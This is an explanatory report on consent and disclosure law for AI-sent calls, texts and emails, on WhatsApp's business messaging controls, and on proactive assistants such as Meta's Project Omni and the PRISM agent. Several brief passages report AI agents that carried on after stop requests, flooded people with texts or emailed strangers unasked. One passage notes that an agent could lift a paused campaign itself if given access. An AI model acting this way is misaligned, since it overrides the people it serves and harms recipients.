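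The law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI Generated Calls* that the proposal's definition of an AI-generated call included only outgoing calls and specifically exempted AI that answers incoming ones, such as a virtual customer service agent. Businesses would not have had to announce the AI on their support lines, so a person who phoned a company could have talked to a machine without being told. Callers may care about that just as much as people who receive calls do.

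In reply comments published by the privacy organisation EPIC, consumer groups supported extra consent and disclosure for some calls that use generative AI, but called them unnecessary for many. NCLC, which had filed comments for 26 groups, wanted both for interactive conversations. This distinction makes sense because a person who hears a recorded reminder has little to lose by not knowing how the company made the voice. Someone talking to an AI, however, may reveal private information or agree to something because they think a person is listening.

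The FCC appears not to have adopted the proposal. The Congressional Research Service's May 2026 review lists the 2024 ruling among the agency's actions but no disclosure rule. It also describes a bill pending in Congress, the QUIET Act, that would require robocallers to disclose when they use AI to imitate a human. Caller ID technology cannot provide this information because it checks where a call comes from, not whether the speaker is a human or an AI.

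### Consent for many companies at once

A person may have agreed to messages from a company they have never heard of. Lead generators run comparison websites, for instance for insurance, and sell visitors' details to companies. One click on such a site can give consent to calls from many companies. In December 2023 the FCC adopted a rule that would have required separate consent for each company.

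The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule on 24 January 2025, three days before it was due to take effect. The court held that the FCC had exceeded its authority by adding restrictions to the Act's term "prior express consent". The FCC formally repealed the rule in July 2025.

A company that buys such a list for its AI sales agent may therefore have legal consent for a call that feels to the recipient like first contact from a stranger. The consent form is still important evidence, and the company should check that it names or otherwise covers the seller. But a record marked "consented" does not mean that the person wants to hear from this company, so an agent should not treat it as a request for a conversation.

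### Withdrawing consent

New FCC rules on how people withdraw consent took effect on 25 November 2026. Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) explains that a caller may now choose a single method for withdrawing consent and ignore requests made any other way. The permitted methods are an automated menu during the call, a reply containing one of seven standard terms such as "stop" or "unsubscribe", and a website or phone number. The caller must state the chosen method clearly in the call or text. A caller that does not choose a method must still accept any reasonable request.

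Businesses had complained that unusual requests were expensive because staff had to process them by hand. The FCC draft also cites an allegation that some people deliberately avoided the standard words to create grounds for a lawsuit. Both complaints are fair for software that only recognises keywords, but they are much weaker for an AI agent, which can understand "please leave me alone". Under the new rules, a company could name "stop" as the only way to opt out, have its agent read "please leave me alone", and legally send another text. Summer Yue may have had a similar problem when OpenClaw carried on after her longer stop messages. A company that uses a language model to message people should have it honour plain requests to stop, even where the law no longer requires it.

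The effect of an opt-out now depends on the message that prompted it. If a person replies "stop" to an appointment reminder, the sender may stop only appointment reminders. If they reply "stop" to an advertisement, they withdraw consent to all marketing calls and texts from that company. The FCC had planned a broader rule, due to apply from 31 January 2027, under which opting out of one kind of informational message would have ended all informational messages from that sender. Banks and consumer groups opposed it because someone who opted out of payment reminders could have lost fraud alerts too.

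Message categories are easy to keep apart when each has its own template, but an agent that writes freely may mix them, for example by adding a discount to an appointment reminder. That message contains an advertisement, so a "stop" reply should end the company's marketing as well. The company can apply the rule correctly only if it records what the agent wrote.

Callers still have up to ten business days to honor an opt-out request. The FCC has asked whether to shorten this, and a joint letter from a bankers' association, a debt collectors' association and the National Consumer Law Center suggested seven. Either period is generous for an automated system, because an agent can send hundreds of messages in ten days and its owner could have it check a list of opt-outs before each one.

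### How much the FCC's rulings bind the courts

The FCC's readings of the TCPA have carried less weight in court since the June 2025 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unwanted faxes. The question was whether a judge in a private lawsuit had to accept the FCC's interpretation of the Act. In 2019 the FCC had decided that the Act does not cover faxes received through an online service. NCLC explains that the lower courts treated that interpretation as binding, so people who had received the faxes online had no claim.

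The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that district courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. They must interpret the Act themselves, giving the FCC's view appropriate respect but not simply deferring to it.

Judges have already used this freedom, including a federal judge in Illinois who held in July 2025 that a text is not a "telephone call" under the provision that lets people sue over the Do Not Call rules. The FCC has long treated texts as calls, and other judges have disagreed with the Illinois reading. The FCC's ruling on AI voices looks fairly secure, because the words "artificial voice" are in the Act and describe generated speech well. The requirement that consent to advertising be in writing looks less secure, because it comes from the FCC's regulations and the Act mentions only "prior express consent". The exception for a single requested text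 is also an FCC interpretation. A company that relies on it, or on the FCC's test for who counts as the sender, now takes some risk that a court will read the Act differently.

### Canada

Canada's anti-spam law has applied since July 2014 to commercial electronic messages, including emails and texts. The sender needs consent before the first message and must identify itself and include a way to unsubscribe. An email that asks for consent to send advertisements is itself a commercial message, so an agent cannot avoid the rule by first emailing a stranger to ask whether it may send an offer.

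Consent can be express or implied. A purchase generally implies consent for two years and an enquiry for six months. Publishing an email address can also imply consent, if the person has not said they don't want such messages and the message is relevant to their work. An agent could therefore rely on an office manager's published address to offer office cleaning, but not to offer a holiday. The sender has to prove that it had consent, so a company needs a record of its agent's basis for writing.

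A message sent in response to a request, an enquiry or a complaint is exempt from the consent, identification and unsubscribe rules. A separate provision lets a business send a quote without consent to someone who asked for one, but still requires the message to identify the sender and include an unsubscribe link. A requested quote appears to qualify under both provisions, and including the link takes the business almost no effort.

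The maximum penalty for a violation is C$1 million for an individual and C$10 million for an organisation. Recipients cannot sue under the law, because the government suspended their right to do so in 2017, before it took effect.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires prior consent for direct marketing by email or text to individuals. It also requires consent for marketing through automated calling systems that work without human intervention, which seems to describe an AI voice agent. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU. They apply to "unsolicited" marketing messages, so a company may answer a person who specifically asked for information, but it cannot treat that request as permission to send something else later.

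Under an exception for existing customers, often called the soft opt-in, a company that got someone's email address while selling them something may use it to advertise its own similar products. It must offer them an easy way to refuse when it collects the address and again in every message. The directive refers to details obtained "in the context of the sale". The UK version adds "negotiations for the sale", which can include a request for a quote even if the person never buys.

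The condition about collecting the address matters when an AI agent answers enquiries. A web form can include a box for refusing marketing, but a customer who simply writes an email doesn't see one, so the company's first reply is probably its earliest chance to offer that choice. If the agent leaves the choice out, the company may be unable to rely on the exception when it wants to follow up.

Businesses have less protection in some countries. The UK's consent rule does not cover marketing emails to a limited company's addresses, although data protection law lets a named employee object to marketing. Germany generally requires consent for marketing emails to businesses too. An agent writing to people across Europe would have to know which country's rules apply, and the simplest solution is to get consent from everyone.

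EU countries set their own penalties. In the UK, a 2025 law raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Disclosing that the sender is an AI

Marketing law generally requires a message to identify the business behind it, but not to disclose whether a person wrote it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that develop AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. People must learn this no later than the first interaction. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

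This duty applies no matter who wrote first, so a chatbot that answers a customer and an agent that emails a stranger both have to disclose. It is less clear whether a single email counts as interacting directly with its recipient. If it does, the rule would help people who hear from a personal assistant that uses its owner's account, as in the case of Katie Jacobs Stanton, because nothing about such an email makes the AI's involvement obvious. The case for disclosure would be weaker if a person reads, edits and sends the email, since the recipient is then dealing with that person.

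US states have different rules on disclosing AI. Maine requires businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with a chatbot if the consumers might otherwise reasonably believe it is human. California prohibits using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote, but a clear disclosure avoids liability. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it if the consumer clearly asks. Utah also requires people in certain licensed occupations to disclose it in some high-risk interactions, even if no one asks.

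Since January 2025, California has also required a business that uses an automatic device to phone people and play a recorded message to tell them if AI generated or significantly altered the voice. A live person must do this before the message begins. The rule covers calls that the device places, so it does not apply to an AI that answers when a customer calls. It may also not apply to an outgoing AI call that holds a conversation, because such a call does not play a prerecorded message.

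Utah's approach suits replies better than first messages. A customer who contacts a business can ask whether the answer came from a machine. Someone who gets an unexpected email from a stranger would have to write back to find out, which would confirm to a possible spammer that the address works, so it is fairer for a first message to include the disclosure.

### One enquiry and three messages

A woman emails a painting firm to ask the price of painting her flat and mentions that a colleague has just bought a house nearby. The firm's AI agent sends her a quote. Three weeks later, having heard nothing, it asks whether she is still interested. It then finds the colleague's personal email address and offers to paint his house. In the second row of the table, the agent uses mobile phones instead of email.

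| | The quote | The follow-up to her | The offer to her colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| US email | Allowed, preferably with an opt-out | Allowed unless she has opted out | Allowed unless he has opted out, with an advertisement label |
| US calls and texts | One text containing only the quote is allowed. An AI-voice call needs her consent | An AI-voice sales call needs written consent. A single text probably does not | An AI-voice sales call needs written consent. A text is risky if he is on the Do Not Call Registry |
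| Canada | Allowed | Allowed within six months of her enquiry | Needs consent or a genuine referral |
| EU and UK | Allowed | UK: allowed if the firm has offered her a way to refuse. EU: less certain, because she has not bought anything | Needs consent |

Every regime allows the agent to send her the quote, at least in writing. If the agent phones her instead, her consent depends on what she asked for. Giving her number so that the firm could call with a price probably counts as consent to a call that only gives the price, but it is not written consent to a sales call in an artificial voice.

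Whether the agent can legally send the follow-up depends on details it may not have. In Canada this depends on the date of her enquiry, and in the UK on whether the first reply offered a way to refuse marketing. In the United States, her enquiry lets the firm text her for three months even if her number is on the Do Not Call Registry, unless she asks it to stop sooner. A person at the firm might remember her and judge that one polite reminder is fine. An agent that handles thousands of enquiries needs these facts in a database, and the software should check them before the agent writes anything.

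Her colleague has not asked for anything, and her enquiry does not count as his. Canada's rules come closest to letting the firm email him. They allow one message without consent after a referral from someone who has a relationship with both sides, such as a customer who is also a friend of the recipient. The message must give the referrer's full name and say that it was sent because of a referral. But the woman only mentioned her colleague and did not suggest that the firm contact him. An agent set up to find new customers could easily mistake her remark for a referral. If it then named her in the email, she might be as annoyed as LinkedIn's users were about their reminders.

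US email law permits the offer to the colleague if it has the required label, address and opt-out, so the law is a poor guide to whether the agent should send the offer. A firm that wants one rule for all four regimes could let its agent answer enquiries, allow one follow-up within three months if its records support one, and hold any message to a new person until someone has checked for consent.

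### Messages that these laws leave out

The email rules mostly don't cover unwanted messages that sell nothing. The thank-you email to Rob Pike promoted no product, so CAN-SPAM probably did not cover it. Canada's law also applies only to commercial messages. The UK's definition of marketing is broader and includes messages that promote the aims of a charity or political party, but a personal thank-you is hard to fit even into that. European data protection law might limit how an organisation collects and uses a stranger's address, but that is a separate question from whether it may send a thank-you.

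In US phone law, the TCPA's rule on artificial voices also covers calls that aren't advertising. If the agent had called Pike's mobile to thank him in an AI voice, it would have needed his consent first. Congress treated automated calls as an intrusion whatever their subject, but it gave people no similar protection from email.

The iLands agents that emailed researchers in 2026 to offer paid fact-checking were advertising a service, so CAN-SPAM would have required an opt-out in their first emails. An email from an agent asking for a donation to keep itself running is harder to classify because the agent may not be selling anything.

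Opt-out rules also depend on each recipient having a manageable number of senders to refuse. Under CAN-SPAM, every new business may send a first email, and opting out of one sender's emails does not affect the others. Opting out was already tiresome when people had to write the messages or buy the lists. If ten thousand small firms each let an AI agent find customers, a person could receive a lawful first email from all of them. The Act does not cap how many people a business may contact or how many businesses may contact one person.

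The exemptions for replies do not depend on whether the answer is correct. The painting firm's agent could quote half the real price and still meet every condition for answering an enquiry. General rules against misleading customers may apply afterwards, but the consent rules do not require the firm to check the price before the agent sends it.

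## WhatsApp and other channels that treat replies and first messages differently

Consent laws are mostly enforced after a message has gone out, when somebody complains or sues, but a messaging platform can stop a message before it arrives. Meta's WhatsApp does this to businesses that use its WhatsApp Business Platform. It treats replies to customers differently from messages the business starts, and it combines approval, trial sends to part of an audience, and caps on volume. These rules apply whether an employee or an AI agent writes the message.

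A business needs a person's consent before messaging them. WhatsApp (2026) requires the consent request to name the business but no longer requires it to mention WhatsApp. Businesses can collect consent in a shop or over the phone, where Meta can't see it, so Meta probably learns of missing consent mainly from complaints.

### The 24-hour window

When a customer messages or calls a business, a 24-hour timer starts, and each further message or call from the customer resets it. Meta's *Service messages* calls this period the customer service window. While the window is open, the business can send text, pictures and documents without prior approval. Once it closes, the business can send only templates that Meta has approved.

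WhatsApp's software checks whether the customer has written in the past day, but not whether the business's message answers them. Someone who asks when a shop opens could receive the opening hours and then several offers the same evening. Meta specifies that promotional text sent in that window is not charged as a marketing template. The FCC's exemption for a single requested text is much narrower. WhatsApp's rule is easier to enforce because the software only has to compare two times, but it lets an agent start messages for a day after the customer writes.

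Meta relies on customers' reactions to discourage this. It scores a business's messages over the past seven days using signals such as blocks, reports, mutes and the reasons people give for blocking, and it gives recent messages more weight.

### Templates for everything else

A template might read "Thank you, [name]! Your order number is [number]." The business submits it with an example value for each blank and supplies the real values each time it sends the message.

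Meta's *Template review* describes a mixture of automated and manual checks that can take up to 24 hours. Software usually decides within minutes, according to Twilio, a company that connects businesses to messaging networks. A person reviews only the templates that the software can't decide on, so Meta can approve a template that nobody there has read. Human review can take up to 48 hours.

Meta rejects templates that look like scams, threaten to shame a customer publicly, or ask for a full card number. A template also can't begin or end with a blank, or have too many blanks for its length.

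Each template also belongs to a category: marketing, authentication (login codes) or utility (order updates and similar information). Twilio warns that Meta alone decides the category and will probably class a template as marketing unless the message results from an explicit customer request. The category affects the price, and marketing templates have the strictest limits.

### Trial sends

Approval does not guarantee that a campaign will reach everyone on the list. Meta's *Template pacing* explains that when a business starts using a new marketing template, Meta may deliver the first messages normally and hold the rest while it waits for customers' reactions. Meta does not publish how many it delivers first. If the reactions are good, it releases the held messages. If the reactions are bad, it drops the held messages and pauses the template.

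If too little feedback arrives in time, Meta releases the messages anyway. It aims to deliver 99% of messages in the fastest campaigns within an hour, even when it has held some back. Companies want time-sensitive offers to arrive promptly, but an hour is little time to discover a mistake. KFC took about an hour to respond to its Kristallnacht alert, and that mistake was unusually obvious.

A similar check, described in Meta's *Business portfolio pacing* (December 2025), covers whole businesses. It applies to those that have sent fewer than 500,000 template messages in the past year and those that Meta is watching for suspicious activity. Meta delivers their large campaigns in batches and reviews feedback before releasing each one. If the feedback suggests abuse, Meta drops the remaining messages and stops the business from sending templates while it investigates.

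### Caps for senders and for recipients

A new business account can message 250 people outside the window in any 24 hours. Meta's *Messaging Limits* sets the higher levels at 2,000, 10,000, 100,000 and unlimited. A business can reach 2,000 by verifying its identity or by using highly rated templates to deliver messages to 2,000 different people within 30 days. Meta also checks the quality of the business's messages before raising the limit.

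After that, the cap rises by one level within six hours if the business sends high-quality messages and has used at least half of its current limit in the past week. The published criteria set no minimum time at each level, so a popular sender could in principle go from 2,000 people a day to no limit in about a day. The rule also gives businesses a reason to send more than they need, because a shop that writes to only a few people never qualifies for a higher cap.

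Before 7 October 2025, Meta also lowered a phone number's cap by one level if its rating was poor for seven days. Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits* states that a falling rating no longer reduces the cap, which leaves pauses and account restrictions to deal with unpopular senders. On the same date, Meta began counting all of an account's phone numbers together, so a business can't get a higher cap by adding numbers, though it can still open more than one account.

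The cap is on the number of people, not the number of messages. If Chris Boyd's assistant had used a new business account, the limit of 250 people would not have stopped it from sending hundreds of texts to him and his wife.

WhatsApp may also restrict how many marketing templates one person gets from all businesses combined, according to Meta's *Per-user marketing template message limits*. The limit depends on how many of these messages the person has been reading and how full their inbox is. Unlike a cap on each sender, a limit for each recipient can prevent the kind of message pile-up that Jeff Sebo had from the iLands agents.

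These recipient limits do not apply in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Japan or South Korea. WhatsApp currently delivers no marketing templates to US numbers.

### A furniture shop's Tuesday

Suppose a furniture shop in Brazil uses an AI agent to handle its WhatsApp messages. At 9:00 on Tuesday a customer asks whether a desk comes in oak. The agent answers in its own words, and it can keep writing freely to her until 9:00 on Wednesday, or later if she writes again.

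At 11:00 the agent goes through Monday's enquiries and finds a man who asked about a sofa at 10:30 on Monday, agreed to receive offers, and has not bought anything. His window closed half an hour ago, so the agent can't write its own message and has to use an approved template, such as "Hello [name], you asked us about [product]. Would you like to know more?" At 10:15 it could have offered him a discount in any words it chose. The template counts towards the shop's daily cap and probably towards the man's own marketing limit. If he answers, a new window opens, and marketing messages sent in that window don't count towards his limit, so a business gains a lot from even a one-word reply.

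At 14:00 the shop, which has a cap of 2,000, starts a campaign to 1,800 customers with a new template. Suppose Meta delivers 300 messages and holds 1,500. Enough people block the shop that the template's rating falls to the lowest level, so Meta pauses the template and drops the 1,500 held messages. The agent can still answer customers and use the shop's well-rated templates.

How a pause ends depends on whether the complaints arrived during a trial send. Under Meta's *Template pausing*, an ordinary pause lasts three hours the first time and six hours the second, and Meta disables the template the third time. After an ordinary pause, an automated campaign resumes by itself unless someone has switched it off. A pause during a trial send lasts until the business lifts it "manually", but a program can do this with a single request to Meta's system, so the shop's agent could lift the pause if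 it had the necessary access. A shop that wants a person to look at the complaints first should not give the agent that access.

The agent could also rewrite the offer and submit it as a new template. Meta rejects a template with the same wording as an existing one, but a business can create up to 100 templates an hour, according to Meta's *Template fundamentals*. Better wording will not help if the customers were annoyed because the shop sent the offer to the wrong people.

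### What approval misses when a model fills the blanks

Reviewing a template works well when the blanks hold only details such as a name or an order number, but less well when a blank can change the meaning of the message. KFC could have submitted "It's [day]! Treat yourself to crispy chicken" with Mother's Day as the example, and a reviewer would have had little reason to object.

Meta also uses machine learning to check the text that goes into the blanks, but doesn't explain what the software looks for or whether it can stop a message. The software might recognise an insult or a common scam, but it probably can't check facts such as whether a sofa will arrive on Thursday.

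A language model makes the problem worse because it can fill a blank with whole sentences. Twilio explains that WhatsApp does not allow blanks at the start or end of a message because they can stand for many words. The template "Hello [name], we have news about your order: [details]. Reply if you need help." follows that rule, but a model could still fill the second blank with a promise of a refund that nobody has approved.

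The business can close much of this gap. Its software can fill the blanks only from the business's records and reject invalid values, such as an invalid date or order number. The agent would then choose only the template and the recipient. It could still choose the wrong recipient, as Shutterfly did.

Trial sends are a poor check on accuracy because they measure how people react. A false offer of 90% off might attract a lot of interest and earn the template a high rating. Customers would complain once the shop refused to honour the discount, but Meta might have released the remaining messages by then.

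Meta's software can also change a marketing message after the business has written it, for instance by extracting a headline or generating a background for a picture. Meta's *Changelog* shows that these changes were on by default in 2025 and have been off by default since 21 April 2026. The new default is better because a company that has checked its wording should not have to search the settings to make sure customers see that wording.

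Replies sent inside the window don't need an approved template. WhatsApp advises businesses to write carefully because good grammar shows that a message "has been considered and reviewed". Good grammar was already doubtful evidence of review in a form letter, and an agent can write a grammatically flawless reply that nobody has reviewed.

### Whose interests the limits serve

Meta charges businesses for the messages it delivers, so it earns more when they send more. It also needs people to keep opening WhatsApp, and they may stop reading business messages if too many are unwanted. Much of the system serves both interests. For example, holding back a campaign that people are blocking protects customers and Meta's future sales.

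The interests are harder to reconcile in Meta's new pricing for marketing messages. *Set a max price for marketing messages (BETA)* describes a feature that lets a business set the most it will pay for each delivery. Meta advises bidding above the published rate to get more messages delivered during holidays and sales. In one of its illustrative estimates, raising the bid by 30% increases deliveries per 1,000 people from 500–570 to 600–650. Any partner company could offer the feature to all its clients from October 2026, and Meta plans to require it in eligible countries from the second quarter of 2027 for businesses that use its dedicated marketing service.

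Bidding may discourage careless mass mailing, since a shop has little reason to pay extra to reach people who will ignore it. But a high bid shows how much the message is worth to the sender. The recipient may not value it at all, and gets none of the money. Meta does not explain whether a higher bid can get a message past a person's marketing limit. If it can, the limit protects people least in the weeks when the most businesses want to reach them.

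Meta also considers how people are likely to react. Meta's *Features* reports that the marketing service delivers up to 9% more of the messages that people are likely to read and click, based on a test of about 12 million messages in India in January 2025. Reads and clicks are better evidence of interest than the sender's budget, but people also click on messages that alarm or mislead them.

The prices used to favour replies more strongly. Meta stopped charging for ordinary replies in November 2024 and started again on 1 October 2026. Under Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform*, each phone number still gets 1,000 free replies a month. If a customer arrives by tapping an advertisement that opens WhatsApp, the business may also get up to seven days of free messages, including marketing. Meta has already earned money from the advertisement.

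Since 15 January 2026, Meta has let AI companies offer general-purpose assistants through WhatsApp's business platform only where the law requires it to. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* lists Brazil, Türkiye and the countries of the European Economic Area. A shop anywhere can still use another company's AI to answer its customers. The excluded assistants would mostly have been answering people who wrote to them first, so the restriction does little to protect people from unwanted messages. Meta may have had other reasons for it, such as the cost of carrying the traffic, but it also sells its own AI agent.

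### Email, US texts and Telegram

Other channels use some of the same controls, but none of those compared here has WhatsApp's combination of a reply window and approved templates.

| | First message | Check of the text beforehand | After the person writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Business Platform | Allowed with the person's agreement and an approved template | Every template, but not replies | Free text for 24 hours |
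| Gmail and Yahoo | Allowed | No approval, only spam filters | No separate rule |
| US business texts | Allowed after registration, with any consent required | Sample messages | The same registration covers replies |
| Telegram bots | Not allowed in a private chat | None | Free text until the person blocks the bot |

Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk email in February 2024. Google counts a sender as bulk if it sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, while Yahoo gives no number. Bulk senders must prove that their email comes from their domain and include a one-click unsubscribe option in marketing messages. Both companies want senders to process unsubscribe requests within two days, much faster than CAN-SPAM requires. They also want fewer than three spam complaints per 1,000 delivered messages, and Google recommends staying below one.

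These rules work best against a large sender with one domain. A sales agent that emails 100 strangers a day is far below Google's bulk threshold, although spam filters still apply to it.

US mobile carriers check businesses before they start texting. A company that uses software to send texts from an ordinary ten-digit number has to register itself and each campaign, describing the campaign's purpose, explaining how people agree to receive the texts, and supplying sample messages. Registration makes it easier to find out who is responsible for a text, which recipients of the iLands emails could not easily do. But the company can later send wording that differs from the samples, so an agent's messages may drift a long way from what the reviewers saw unless a filter or a complaint stops them.

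Telegram has the simplest rule. A bot (an account run by software) can't start a private conversation. The person has to write to it first or add it to a group. No reviewer has to judge whether a stranger would welcome the message, because the bot can't send it. The rule would be too strict for a delivery company that needs to reach a customer who has never opened its bot. But it is lenient after the first contact, because someone who tried a bot once in March may still get messages from it in December unless they block it.

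These business and bot rules do not cover an assistant that writes through its owner's personal account, but a limit that WhatsApp began testing in October 2025 would. According to MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025), it would cap how many messages a person or business can send each month to unknown people who have not replied. WhatsApp was still trying out different numbers. The cap would restrain an agent that messages strangers without slowing its conversations with people who answer. It would not have helped Boyd's wife, because she was not a stranger to him.

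## Chatbots that message their own users first

A chatbot may message a past user who hasn't asked to hear from it. The recipient is the system's own user, so an unwanted message burdens no outsider. But the user may have little say in whether the bot writes. An OpenClaw owner can switch off the agent's regular check, whereas when a company runs the chatbot, the company is the principal. It decides when the bot writes first, and it may profit when the user comes back.

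### Meta's Project Omni

In July 2025 *Business Insider* reported that Meta was training chatbots to send follow-up messages to people who had talked to them. The report drew on guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling company where the work was known as Project Omni. The bots were made with AI Studio, a Meta tool for designing chatbot characters without programming, and would message people on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025).

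Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes a sample message from a chatbot character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic". The message contains a hope that the user is having a "harmonious day", a question about new favourite soundtracks and an offer of ideas for the next movie night, but no news that the user needs to know.

*The Decoder* reports that a bot could write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and then only once. Meta told *Business Insider* that a bot would not write again if the user ignored the follow-up. Bots also had to keep a positive tone and avoid sensitive topics that the user had not raised.

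This is less intrusive than LinkedIn's two reminders, and much less so than Telegram's rule, under which a bot can keep writing until the person blocks it. But five messages is a low threshold. Someone choosing a film for the evening can send that many in a few minutes without wanting to hear from the bot next week. If the limit applies to each bot separately, a person who tried ten characters could get ten follow-ups.

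Alignerr's guidelines gave two aims, to provide value for users and to improve "re-engagement and user retention". Meta had a strong commercial interest in the second. Engadget reports that Meta expected its generative AI products to bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and estimated that the figure could reach $1.4 trillion by 2035. Fortune (2025) described a Meta announcement in October 2025 as the first large-scale step towards making AI chats part of its core advertising business. Meta can benefit from a conversation that helps to sell advertisements even if the user gets little out of it.

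Meta was still testing Omni in July 2025, and the reports from that month do not show whether the company later released it widely.

Other assistants message users first for different reasons. OpenClaw's check looks for things that need the owner's attention. ProMemAssist, a research prototype for smart glasses, estimates how much the wearer is holding in mind and times its messages accordingly. Omni's published limits depend on what the user did over the past two weeks, but not on whether the user is busy now or needs anything.

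### When a message is worth sending

An assistant can make two mistakes. It can send a message that the user doesn't want, or stay silent when the user would have wanted one. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the message, *F* the cost of an unwanted message, and *M* the cost of staying silent when the user wanted it. Sending has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and silence has an expected cost of *pM*. Sending is better when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to:

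*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

Suppose an assistant learns in the afternoon that tomorrow's 9:00 train is cancelled, but it isn't sure that its user still plans to travel. An unneeded alert does 1 unit of harm, and missing the news does 4. The threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the assistant should send the alert if there is more than a 20% chance that the user needs it. If the news arrives at three in the morning and the alert would wake the user, an unneeded alert might do 20 units of harm. The threshold then rises to 20/(20 + 4), or about 0.83. Only the ratio of the two harms affects the threshold, so the choice of unit doesn't matter.

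Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, set out this way of deciding in 1999 in his work on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the program can take the next step. Tang and colleagues explain that the classic analysis compares doing nothing, starting a dialogue and acting automatically.

Suppose the assistant has a third option at three in the morning, which is to leave a silent notification. This adds clutter, counted as a loss of 0.5, plus a further loss of 1 if the user wanted the news and sees it late. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the news, the expected loss is 0.5 + *p*, compared with 4*p* for doing nothing and 20(1 − *p*) for waking the user. The assistant should therefore do nothing if *p* is below about 0.17, leave the notification if *p* is between 0.17 and 0.93, and wake the user only if *p* is higher. Without the silent option, it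 should wake the user if *p* is above about 0.83.

Tang and colleagues also point out that an assistant that stays silent can still speak later. *M* should therefore measure only the harm caused by the delay. If *M* is just 0.2 when the user hears about the train at seven instead of three, the threshold for waking them is 0.99.

The formula protects users only if whoever sets its values counts the harm to users. Suppose a company gains *B* from every message it sends, because some people return and see advertisements. If it includes that gain in the calculation, its threshold falls to (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *M*). With *F* = 1 and *M* = 4, a gain of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, and a gain of more than 1 makes the threshold negative, so every message passes.

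### PRISM, an agent with a threshold

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar rule into an agent that follows what a person is doing and offers help unasked. The agent estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept an offer. It speaks if the probability of acceptance is at least *F*/(*F* + *nM*), where *n* is the probability of need. With *F* = 1 and *M* = 4, the threshold is 0.2 when the need is certain and 0.5 when *n* is 0.25. The derivation treats need and acceptance as independent, although people presumably accept help more readily when they need it.

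An appendix gives a different formula, *nM*/(*F* + *nM*), as the default in the code, which reverses the effect of need. With the same costs, the threshold would be 0.5 when *n* is 0.25 and 0.8 when the need is certain, so the agent would become less likely to help as the need became clearer. The formula may be a misprint, but according to the appendix, the reported results use the default version, so there is some doubt about which rule the researchers tested.

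PRISM was trained on 1,800 examples from ProactiveBench, a collection of records of people coding, writing and going about daily life, and tested on 233 others. Three language models voted on whether the user needed help at each point and would probably accept it. One of them was DeepSeek-R1, the larger model that acted as PRISM's teacher, so the votes could have favoured PRISM. As a check, seven volunteers labelled 229 events, and their majority view matched the models' verdict 89.1% of the time.

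The main results are below. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of the agent's offers that were wanted with the share of wanted help that it offered.

| | Offers that were unwanted | Wanted help that the agent offered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.85% | 98.11% | 64.60 |
| Qwen2-7B-Proactive, an earlier proactive agent | 50.22% | 100% | 66.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, the model PRISM builds on | 26.67% | 73.79% | 73.34 |
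| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.64% | 98.12% | 83.28 |
| PRISM | 22.94% | 98.88% | 86.61 |

Fu and colleagues summarise their results as a 22.78% fall in false alarms and a 20.14% gain in F1. The F1 figure is PRISM's lead over Qwen2-7B-Proactive in points, not percent. The false-alarm figure doesn't match their detailed results, which show a fall of 27.28 points against the same system.

That comparison also makes PRISM look better than it is, because Qwen3-8B, without any of PRISM's training, already made far fewer unwanted offers than the older agent. PRISM lowered the rate by less than four more points, though it also offered much more of the help that users wanted. Against DeepSeek-R1, the strongest alternative, PRISM had 4.70 points fewer false alarms and an F1 score 3.33 points higher. When people rather than models judged the offers, 25.91% of PRISM's were unwanted. That rate may be tolerable in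 a coding tool, but people would soon tire of it if every offer sent a notification to their phone.

The experiments also show how much the formula depends on good probability estimates. On Qwen3-8B without PRISM's training, a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored an F1 of 80.74, while a threshold that varied with the estimated need scored 70.29. Fu and colleagues attribute the gap to the untrained model's unreliable estimates. Even after training and a further correction, PRISM's estimates of need were off by about 12 percentage points on average. A developer who can't check the estimates against real outcomes may do better with a simpler rule.

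When the estimates are good enough, developers can adjust the penalties *F* and *M* without retraining the model. Raising *F* from a quarter of *M* to 1.2 times *M* cut the share of unwanted offers from 29.59% to about 23%, but the agent went from missing none of the moments when the user wanted help to missing about a tenth of them.

### What acceptance leaves out

The judges in these tests read a record of what somebody had been doing, and PRISM never interrupted anyone. The tests therefore did not measure the effects of real interruptions, a limit that Fu and colleagues acknowledge. A programmer might accept a correct suggestion and still lose her train of thought. They also note that the harm from missed help or an interruption changes from moment to moment, while PRISM gives each a fixed weight. Missed help does more harm near a deadline, and an interruption does less when someone is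 visibly stuck.

In one experiment, PRISM ignored whether users needed help and considered only whether they were likely to accept it, and 62.5% of its offers were false alarms. The researchers attribute this to users often accepting suggestions that are helpful but badly timed.

The false-alarm rate also doesn't measure how many unwanted offers an assistant makes. An assistant that makes 40 offers a day, 10 of them unwanted, has the same rate as one that makes four a day, one of them unwanted. Tang and colleagues recommend reporting false interventions per hour and how long people take to resume their work.

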